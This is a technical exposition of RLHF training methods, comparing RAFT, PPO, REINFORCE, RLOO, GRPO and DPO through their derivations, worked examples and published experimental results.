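Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the chosen responses from 112,000 preference pairs and used the result as the starting point for both methods. A 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same kind of pairs, matched the human choice about 75% of the time. Responses could be up to 128 tokens long.

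The main measures were the mean reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and the *perplexity* on held-out chosen responses. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so a rise suggests that training has damaged the model's general language ability.

| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
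| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, k = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, k = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

Both RAFT models in the table used a temperature of 1.0 and no KL penalty. The dataset's chosen responses averaged a reward of 1.873. In the main comparison, RAFT with k = 32 scored 0.22 higher in reward than PPO with β = 0.1 and also had lower perplexity. It scored only 0.13 higher than PPO with β = 0.05. That PPO run slightly outscored RAFT with k = 8, but its perplexity was much worse. Dong and colleagues report that RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better only above a reward of about 1.85. PPO may be the better choice for a small change to the model.

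Seven people and GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 random test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. The table gives wins, losses and ties for RAFT with k = 32.

| Opponent | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 65–32–3 | 66–14–20 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 69–28–3 | 44–32–24 |
| RAFT, k = 8 | 48–37–15 | 40–24–36 |

People clearly preferred RAFT to PPO with β = 0.1. They also preferred it to PPO with β = 0.05, by 44 to 32, but this is weak evidence because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. GPT-4 gave RAFT a large lead over both, but RAFT's responses were over 20% longer than PPO's, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, although the prompt included an instruction not to.

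RAFT was also faster than PPO. Averaged over three runs on eight GPUs, it took 5 hours with k = 8, 6.05 hours with k = 16 and 7.05 hours with k = 32. The time rose slowly with k because the larger settings needed only 10 to 12 rounds. The fastest PPO configuration took about 8.7 hours, but it used β = 0.01, so the time and quality results for PPO come from different settings.

### How far the PPO baseline can be trusted

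RAFT and PPO trained different parameters. RAFT updated all of LLaMA-7B's weights. PPO ran out of memory when the researchers tried that, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for PPO, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. RAFT had a practical advantage on that hardware because it didn't need LoRA. But LoRA may have limited how much PPO could learn, so the difference in reward can't be credited to the algorithm alone.

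The search for good PPO settings covered only three KL coefficients, two learning rates and two choices for the number of passes over each batch. Most other settings came from a public software package. Xu and colleagues later found that implementation choices of this kind can decide whether PPO beats DPO. PPO also drew one response per prompt, while the best RAFT run drew 32, so the methods differed in how widely they explored as well as in their loss.

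Reward and perplexity don't measure each policy's KL divergence from the starting model. RAFT also has no special protection against a poor reward model. Dong and colleagues tested this by training policies with RAFT and PPO on weaker reward models, using the 3-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Both methods over-optimised. Under the weakest reward model, built on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO by that measure but then declined steeply.

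The experiment supports the modest conclusion that, on limited hardware, RAFT was easier to run than PPO and did at least as well. It did not include DPO or a REINFORCE-style method.

### Other methods in the family

RAFT is one of several methods that filter a model's own outputs and train on what remains. With language models, this is usually called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. Rejection sampling in the strict statistical sense accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, so the accepted responses follow the optimal RLHF policy exactly. But with β = 0.1, a response one point below the maximum would be accepted only about once in 22,000 tries. RAFT instead keeps the best of k responses, which guarantees one training example for every k samples.

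The idea goes back at least to *expert iteration*, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used to train a program for the board game Hex. Unlike RAFT, expert iteration uses a tree search to find good moves. A neural network learns to predict those moves and then guides the next search. Expert iteration beat REINFORCE at Hex, but tree search looks many moves ahead, so the result is weak evidence about best-of-k.

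*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the loop to reasoning. It keeps one worked solution per problem if the final answer is right, retries failed problems with the correct answer as a hint, and restarts training from the original model each round.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps every response above a reward threshold and fine-tunes several times on the same samples, raising the threshold each time. On German-to-English translation, one round of sampling followed by four fine-tuning steps raised the average reward from 70.9 to 77.8, while PPO with a similar amount of data reached 71.6. A second round of sampling raised ReST's reward to 83.1. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the starting model, but their ranking of the versions did not match the reward. They favoured models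 trained with only one round of sampling. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from familiar text.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for mathematics and code by using right-or-wrong rewards and one fine-tuning step per round. Many responses to a prompt can then tie for the highest reward, so the developer must decide how many to keep. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that keeping them all biases training towards easy prompts. With ten samples per problem, one that the policy solves 90% of the time supplies about nine examples, while one that it solves 10% of the time supplies about one. Yao and colleagues instead varied the number of samples per prompt, based partly on its success rate, and RAFT converged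 two to four times as fast.

The choice of how many correct responses to keep can have a large effect. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, tests RAFT variants on a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on every correct response gave a score of 51.2, and keeping at most five per prompt gave 67.2, so a comparison between RAFT and another method can depend heavily on which version of RAFT the researchers ran.

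Meta used rejection sampling on a large scale for Llama 2. The main difference from RAFT was that only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its selected answers. At first, each version learned only from samples drawn from the version before. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta's researchers fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds. They used rejection sampling alone until the fourth version, then followed it with PPO. They describe rejection sampling as exploring more broadly, with many responses per prompt, and PPO as going deeper, because each sample comes from a policy that has just been updated.

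Developers still use the technique alongside other methods. To build fine-tuning data for Llama 3, they typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and used a reward model to select the best one, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose developers first used GRPO to train specialist models for different domains. They then collected the specialists' best outputs through rejection sampling and fine-tuned a single model on them to combine the specialists' skills.

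## How does REINFORCE-style RLHF work?

REINFORCE-style methods train on every response they sample, whereas RAFT samples several responses to each prompt and trains only on the best one. They compare each response's reward with a *baseline*, a value that represents a typical reward. Training makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable, with larger changes for rewards further from the baseline. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and researchers took it up for RLHF in 2023 and 2024 as a simpler alternative to PPO.

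### One response, one action

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a reward. PPO treats each token as an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. But a reward model scores only complete responses, so Ahmadian and colleagues treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action. This makes it a *bandit* problem, which is a problem with only one decision.

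For one prompt x, the policy should maximise its average KL-adjusted reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y), \qquad R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it or its gradient directly. Developers could estimate an average by sampling from the policy, but the gradient of J contains ∇π, which is not a probability distribution and so gives them nothing to sample from. The *log-derivative trick* solves this. By the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own responses:

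$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{y} R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

R also depends on θ through its KL term. Differentiating that term adds −β Σ π ∇log π to the gradient, which equals −β ∇Σ π. The probabilities always sum to one, so this extra term is zero, and the training program can treat R as a fixed number.

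To estimate the gradient, the program samples responses, multiplies each one's ∇log π by its R, and averages the results. In *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the code doesn't need to multiply by π(y|x), because more probable responses already appear more often in the sample.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token receives the same weight. If a good answer contains one bad sentence, REINFORCE raises the probability of that sentence along with the rest. The sentence's own effect on the reward can be isolated only by averaging over many responses, some with the sentence and some without it.

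### Why subtract a baseline?

The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off. Suppose a policy chooses between response A, with a reward of 11, and response B, with a reward of 10. Its probability of choosing A is σ(θ), and θ = 0, so the two responses are equally likely. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.25. Sampling A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These average 0.25, but both are at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and the estimate from B has the wrong sign.

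Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards fixes this. The estimate from A becomes 0.5 × 0.5 and the estimate from B becomes (−0.5) × (−0.5), so both equal 0.25.

The subtraction is safe because a baseline b contributes nothing to the gradient on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

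The proof takes b outside the sum, so b can depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. Any such b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a b close to the typical reward also removes most of the noise.

Baselines were part of REINFORCE from the start. Lambert expands the name as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is ∇log π.

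The simplest baseline is the *moving average* of all rewards so far in training:

$$b_{\mathrm{MA}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x_s,y_s)$$

The sum covers the rewards from all S steps so far, where x_s and y_s are the prompt and response at step s. This baseline takes almost no computation and works with one sample per prompt, but it is the same for every prompt. If responses to an easy prompt score around 5, responses to a hard one score around 1, and the moving average is 3, REINFORCE raises the probability of even a poor answer to the easy prompt and lowers the probability of even a good answer to the hard one. These errors cancel out over many samples, but they add noise when there are fewer.

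### The leave-one-out baseline

RLOO gives each prompt its own baseline by comparing each response's reward with the mean of the other k − 1:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

The policy samples the other responses independently of y_i, so their mean meets the condition in the proof. Each response therefore supplies its own gradient estimate and helps form the baseline for the others.

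Ahmadian and colleagues took the method from *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), in which Kool, van Hoof and Welling trained a model to solve the Travelling Salesman Problem. The same three researchers credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016) in their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020).

In each training step, the program samples k responses to every prompt in the batch, scores them, subtracts the KL term from the scores, computes the bracketed weights and updates the policy. It then samples again from the updated policy.

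The estimate is correct on average for any k of at least 2. With k = 2, the baseline is a single noisy reward, so each weight has twice the variance of the reward itself. The weight's variance is only a third higher than the reward's with k = 4, and a seventh higher with k = 8. Increasing k further therefore improves the baseline very little, though averaging over more responses still makes the gradient less noisy.

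### A batch of four responses

Suppose the policy generates four responses to one prompt, with true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. For the last response, the mean of the others is 2, so its RLOO weight is 6 − 2 = +4. For the first, the mean of the others is 11/3, so its weight is −2.67. The table shows the bracketed weights, before RLOO divides by k, and the weights RAFT would use. It also shows two ways the reward model might score the responses incorrectly.

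| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True rewards** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| RLOO weight | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | +4 |
| RAFT weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Noisy rewards** | 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| RLOO weight | −2.97 | −1.63 | +2.37 | +2.23 |
| RAFT weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **One extreme reward** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| RLOO weight | −20.67 | −19.33 | −18 | +58 |
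| RAFT weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With accurate rewards, both methods raise the probability of the best response. RLOO also lowers the probabilities of the two worst and gives zero weight to the response whose reward of 3 equals the average. RAFT lowers the others only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

If noise puts the third response just ahead of the fourth, RAFT trains only on the third, which is really average, instead of the fourth, which is the best. RLOO also mistakenly gives the third response a large positive weight, but it gives the fourth nearly as much weight and still gives the two weak responses negative weights.

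The difference grows over many prompts. RLOO's weights are linear in the rewards, so random errors that average zero leave the average weights unchanged. RAFT's weights depend on which response ranks first, so whenever an error puts the wrong one first, the best response contributes nothing. Ahmadian and colleagues describe this sensitivity to ranking errors as a major drawback of RAFT.

An extreme reward, by contrast, affects RLOO more than RAFT. If the reward model gives the fourth response 60 instead of 6, RAFT's update stays the same, while RLOO's becomes about fifteen times as large and sharply lowers the probability of the third response, which is average. Neither method protects against systematic errors, such as the bias toward emoji that Dong and colleagues found in their reward model.

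### The case against PPO's extra parts

PPO also learns from every response it samples, but unlike REINFORCE, it uses *Generalized Advantage Estimation* (GAE) and *clipping*. GAE calculates each token's advantage by blending the response's final reward with the value network's predictions along the way, in proportions set by a number λ between 0 and 1. Clipping removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved more than a set fraction, typically 10% to 20%, in the favoured direction since the policy sampled the response.

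Lowering λ reduces variance but increases bias. Suppose the value network predicts a final reward of 2.0 before a certain token and 2.3 after it, and the finished response scores 1.5. Leaving the KL penalty aside, λ = 0 gives the token an advantage of 2.3 − 2.0 = +0.3, and λ = 1 gives it 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. The λ = 0 estimate is less noisy because it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote afterwards, but it is wrong whenever the value network is wrong.

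Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this trade-off is a bad one for RLHF. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates vary much less than those of a model with random or weak initial parameters. Earlier researchers were using models of the latter kind when they found REINFORCE too noisy for language tasks, where the policy chooses from a huge vocabulary at every step.

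To test this, they trained a Llama-7B model with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, setting λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in λ, up to 1, where PPO no longer uses the value network's predictions in place of actual rewards. This preliminary experiment used one model and one dataset, and measured only the reward.

Clipping had little effect in these runs. It was active on less than 5% of the loss in an average batch for every combination of model and dataset. Turning it off did no harm, and also removing the probability ratio, with λ = 1, slightly improved the reward. Clipping guards against updates that move the policy far from the one that produced the samples, so it was rarely needed here because the policy changed slowly. It can matter more in other settings.

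The last argument against a value network is that its task is hard. The reward model scores only the finished response, so earlier tokens receive only KL penalties, yet the value network must predict the final score from a partial response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, notes that this is especially hard with long chains of reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

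*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case by contrasting RLHF with StarCraft II. The game is slow to simulate, responds to moves unpredictably, and gives rewards throughout play. In RLHF, a language model can finish a response quickly, each new token is simply added to the text, and one reward arrives at the end. The paper concludes that PPO was designed for harder problems than RLHF. Some noise remains even though each token has a predictable effect, because the policy still samples the rest of the response at random. The claim that this noise is small rests mainly on the strong starting model.

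With λ = 1 and no clipping or ratio, PPO becomes what Ahmadian and colleagues call *vanilla policy gradient*. It still treats each token as an action and trains a value network, but uses the network only as a baseline. The λ experiment is therefore evidence against replacing actual rewards with predictions, but not against using a value network as a baseline. REINFORCE also removes the value network.

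Later results mostly support the finding on λ, but they also make PPO look better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, in which PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to GRPO at λ = 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes two projects that used λ = 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero found PPO stable, and Logic-RL found that PPO clearly beat both GRPO and REINFORCE++. A poor result for PPO may therefore be due to a default λ that suits other problems.

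However, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO with λ = 1 became unstable when trained on only four problems, with values overflowing from about step 100 in one run. Training with λ below 1 was stable, but those runs used a different selection of eight problems, so λ was not the only difference.

The argument against PPO also assumes that the reward arrives only at the end of the response. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test tasks that reward intermediate steps, which would give a value network more to learn from. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues repeated the argument that the variance in RLHF is too low to justify PPO's safeguards, but they presented both PPO and REINFORCE because developers still use both.

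### How GRPO, ReMax and REINFORCE++ differ from RLOO

Several other methods also drop the value network. They differ mainly in their baselines and in how much of PPO they keep.

| Method | Baseline | Divides by | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Mean reward of the other k − 1 responses | Nothing | No | In the reward |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response | Nothing | No | In the reward |
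| GRPO | Mean reward of the group | Standard deviation of the group | Yes | In the loss |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean over the whole batch | Standard deviation of the batch | Yes | In the reward |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Mean reward of the group, then of the batch | Standard deviation of the batch | Yes | In the loss |

ReMax samples one response to train on and generates another by always picking the most probable next token. The reward of this *greedy* response is the baseline. Because the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, the gradient stays correct on average. ReMax never trains on the greedy response, whereas RLOO trains on every response it generates.

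DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the choice of mean hardly matters. If μ is the group mean and b_i is the mean of the other responses, then:

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

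Subtracting the group mean therefore gives RLOO's weights multiplied by a constant, which changing the learning rate can cancel. In the four-response batch, the differences from the mean are −2, −1, 0 and 3, and multiplying them by 4/3 gives the RLOO weights.

Dividing by the standard deviation turns those distances into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 would produce the same GRPO weights, although the responses are almost equally good, while RLOO's weights would be a hundredth as large. GRPO can therefore magnify tiny differences that are mostly reward-model noise.

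With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Suppose c of the k responses are correct. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update, before any clipping or KL penalty, equals the average ∇log π of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation √(c(k−c))/k. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of this number. With k = 8, the multiplier for a prompt with one correct response is 66% of the multiplier for an evenly split prompt under GRPO, but 44% without the division.

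The division also makes GRPO's average update depend on k. Bay and Yearick calculate that, in a one-parameter model with eight samples, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets 54% of the update it would get with unlimited samples. RLOO's average update is the same for every k.

If all k responses are correct, or all are wrong, RLOO and GRPO give every response a weight of zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups with k = 8 on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. RAFT would still train on one of the responses when all of them are correct.

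GRPO also differs from RLOO in that it keeps PPO's clipping, averages over the tokens of each response, and puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies moving the penalty by arguing that a penalty in the reward adds up over all the tokens, so it may discourage long responses. The KL penalty in RLOO's reward adds up in the same way.

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to GRPO's standard deviation because it is computed from a few samples and can be close to zero, which makes the weights very large. REINFORCE++ uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, often 1,024 responses or more. This works with one response per prompt, but like the moving average, the batch mean is the same for easy and hard prompts. For reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend their other version, which first subtracts the mean of each prompt's group.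 Their objection doesn't apply to RLOO, which doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

These methods may perform similarly in practice for general chat. In a test by Hu and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GRPO scored 46.8 on a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ 46.7, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6.

### Three methods in one form

The gradients of DPO, RAFT and RLOO look different in their original notation, but all three are weighted sums of the same quantity. For each prompt, the update moves the policy in the direction:

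$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, rejection sampling, DPO, PPO and GRPO by the source of their responses and the weight each response receives. In the table, r̂_θ is DPO's implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Usual source of responses | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | k samples from the current policy | (1/k) × (R_i − mean reward of the others) |
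| RAFT | k samples from the current policy | 1 for the highest-scoring response, 0 for the rest |
| DPO | A fixed dataset of pairs | +β σ(r̂_θ(x, y_r) − r̂_θ(x, y_c)) for the chosen response, and minus the same amount for the rejected one |

RLOO's weights and DPO's weights each sum to zero, so both methods raise the probability of some responses and lower that of others. RAFT's weights are never negative. DPO's weights depend only on which of the two responses the annotator preferred and how well the policy already separates them, not on how much better the preferred response was.

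### RLOO with two samples

RLOO comes closest to DPO when k = 2. Each response is then the other's baseline, and the two weights are equal and opposite:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_1 - R_2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big)$$

Minimising the contrastive loss −½(R₁ − R₂)(log π_θ(y₁|x) − log π_θ(y₂|x)), with the reward gap R₁ − R₂ held fixed, gives the same update. Its gradient contains the same difference, ∇log π_θ(y₁|x) − ∇log π_θ(y₂|x), as DPO's gradient, but with a different coefficient.

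At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.05. RLOO gives a pair with a reward gap of 3 a weight of 1.5, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 a weight of 0.05. If the reward model puts two nearly equal responses in the wrong order, the error has little effect on the RLOO update because the pair's weight is small, whereas DPO gives that pair the same weight as every other pair.

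The KL penalty creates a further difference. R is the reward minus β times the log-ratio, which is the reward minus DPO's implicit reward, so the gap in R is:

$$R_1 - R_2 = \big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

RLOO's weight therefore shrinks as the implicit reward gap approaches the real one, and it reaches zero when they are equal. DPO's derivation shows that the two gaps are equal for every pair under the optimal policy. Suppose y₁'s reward is one point higher than y₂'s and β = 0.1. When the log-ratios are +2 and −3, the implicit gap is 0.5 and RLOO's weight on y₁ is 0.25. At +5 and −5, the weight is zero. At +15 and −15, it is −1, so RLOO narrows the implicit gap, whereas DPO would still widen it, although only weakly.

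For a given pair of samples, RLOO's update also matches the gradient of a squared loss, (1/4β) times the square of the difference between the two gaps. IPO, the alternative to DPO from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, also uses a squared loss, but its target gap is the same for every pair, whereas RLOO's depends on the reward model's scores. DPO run on fresh pairs labelled with the same reward model would differ from two-sample RLOO only in how it weights each pair.

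## What did the 2024 test of REINFORCE against DPO and RAFT find?

In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere compared REINFORCE-style methods with DPO, RAFT and PPO. RLOO had the highest win rate in all three settings. With four samples per prompt, it led DPO by 11.3 percentage points on summarisation, but by only 4.7 and 2.2 points in the two dialogue settings. Its lead over RAFT with four samples was smaller still. REINFORCE with one sample per prompt beat DPO on summarisation but lost to it on dialogue, so the results support multi-sample RLOO, not REINFORCE in general.

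### How the test worked

In the first setting, the researchers trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the other two, they trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on dialogue from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. TL;DR supplied 116,000 prompts with human-written summaries and 93,000 preference pairs. HH supplied 112,000 preference pairs but no separate demonstrations, so the researchers used its chosen responses for SFT.

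Within each setting, every method started from the same SFT model. RLOO, RAFT, REINFORCE, vanilla policy gradient and PPO all learned from the scores of a shared reward model, while DPO learned directly from the preference pairs. RLOO and RAFT each ran with k = 2 and k = 4. REINFORCE drew one response per prompt and used a moving average of past rewards as its baseline. The online methods made two updates per batch of responses, so their samples were slightly out of date by the second update.

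The researchers then tested each model on about 1,000 held-out prompts, with the model always picking its most probable next token. GPT-4 compared each answer with the human-written summary on TL;DR and with the dataset's chosen response on HH. For TL;DR, the researchers told GPT-4 that a good summary is precise and concise. For HH, they asked only which response was more helpful, and allowed the verdict "Neither".

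### The win rates

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to the fixed opponent.

| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
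| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

On HH with Pythia, even the best model beat the dataset's chosen responses in less than 50% of comparisons.

The table has no row for the SFT models, so it is hard to tell how much each method improved on its starting point. For TL;DR, a rough guide is the 45.2% win rate of the SFT model in *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which used the same dataset and model size. If the Cohere team's SFT model had a similar win rate, DPO added about 20 points and RLOO with k = 4 added about 30.

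The main comparisons are easier to read as differences in percentage points:

| Comparison | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4, minus DPO | +11.3 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| RLOO, k = 2, minus DPO | +7.6 | +8.6 | +0.3 |
| RAFT, k = 4, minus DPO | +6.6 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| RAFT, k = 2, minus DPO | +5.5 | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| REINFORCE minus DPO | +4.1 | −1.1 | −6.6 |
| RLOO minus RAFT, both k = 4 | +4.7 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
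| RLOO minus RAFT, both k = 2 | +2.1 | +9.9 | +3.8 |

Averaged over the three settings, REINFORCE won 54.6% of the time, DPO won 55.8%, and RAFT with k = 4 won 59.5%. RAFT, an "RL-free" method, also beat DPO in every setting, which is a first hint that fresh samples may matter at least as much as a reinforcement-learning loss.

Moving from REINFORCE to RLOO with k = 4 raised the win rate by 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points. RLOO has a better baseline, but it also trains on four times as many responses per prompt. REINFORCE did not get four times as many prompts or steps to compensate, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from each difference.

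The size of that gain is slightly at odds with the paper's argument that noisy gradients are not a practical problem in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues support the argument by measuring how concentrated the Llama SFT model's predictions are. After the first token, the model puts about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16. But a method that averages over four responses and uses a less noisy baseline still did much better than one that does neither. Noise may be low enough for REINFORCE to work, but high enough that reducing it still helps.

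### Why RLOO did better than RAFT

Ahmadian and colleagues plotted test reward throughout training to check whether learning from every response made RLOO more efficient than RAFT. With equal k, RLOO's reward was higher than RAFT's in every setting. RLOO with k = 2 also matched or beat RAFT with k = 4, although it generated half as many responses per step. The ranking was the same when they plotted reward against the total number of responses generated.

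The win rates favour RLOO less consistently than the reward curves do. RLOO with k = 2 beat RAFT with k = 4 by 1.0 point on TL;DR and 5.5 points on HH with Pythia, but lost by 1.1 points on HH with Llama. The reward curves are therefore better evidence of how well each method optimises the reward than of how good its answers are.

Two further experiments examined conditions in which RAFT might keep the wrong response. In the first, the researchers trained Pythia on HH with k = 2 and compared a KL penalty of β = 0.1 with larger penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.1, RAFT and RLOO ended at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and RLOO had the higher reward. At the larger values, RAFT had both lower reward and higher KL divergence than RLOO.

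This is because RAFT uses the penalty only to rank responses. Suppose β = 1 and two responses have the same reward, but their log-ratios to the reference model are 8 and 10. RAFT keeps the first and makes it even more probable. RLOO weights the first by +1 and the second by −1, so it also makes the second, which has drifted further from the reference model, less probable.

This test has limited practical relevance. The problem did not appear at β = 0.03 or 0.1, the values used in the main experiments. The researchers argue that a low β is not always possible, because the right value depends on the data and the base model. The test also used only k = 2, which gives RAFT the fewest responses to choose from.

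In the second experiment, the researchers added normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation σ of 1, 3 or 5, to the reward model's scores. They then tracked the reward without the noise. It fell for both methods, and much further for RAFT at σ = 3 and σ = 5.

If one response is truly a point better than another, and each score gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, RAFT picks the worse one with probability Φ(−1/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 24% at σ = 1, 41% at σ = 3 and 44% (nearly chance) at σ = 5. The rewards of most of the Llama models' HH responses had a standard deviation of about 1.7 (a variance of about 3), so the two larger noise levels exceeded the natural spread of the scores.

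The noise was also independent from one response to the next, so the experiment did not test the effect of systematic errors, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers.

### Length, fluency and diversity

Ahmadian and colleagues also checked whether training had harmed the models' language. The next table covers the Llama models on HH, ordered from longest answers to shortest. Length is in tokens, and perplexity is computed on the dataset's chosen responses. The two diversity scores measure the variety of single tokens and of adjacent token pairs.

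| Method | Length | Diversity, single tokens | Diversity, pairs | Perplexity | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 104.4 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 33.8 | not reported |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 62.4 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 30.1 | 3.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 27.6 | 3.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 29.2 | 3.0 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 52.8 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| REINFORCE | 47.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
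| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 39.0 | 3.7 |
| PPO | 16.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 40.4 | 2.3 |

RLOO, RAFT and REINFORCE had similar perplexities, all lower than DPO's and far lower than PPO's. RLOO's higher win rate therefore did not come with worse fluency, at least by this measure.

The diversity scores may mostly reflect length, since longer texts repeat more words. From PPO to DPO, diversity falls as length rises, without exception in either column.

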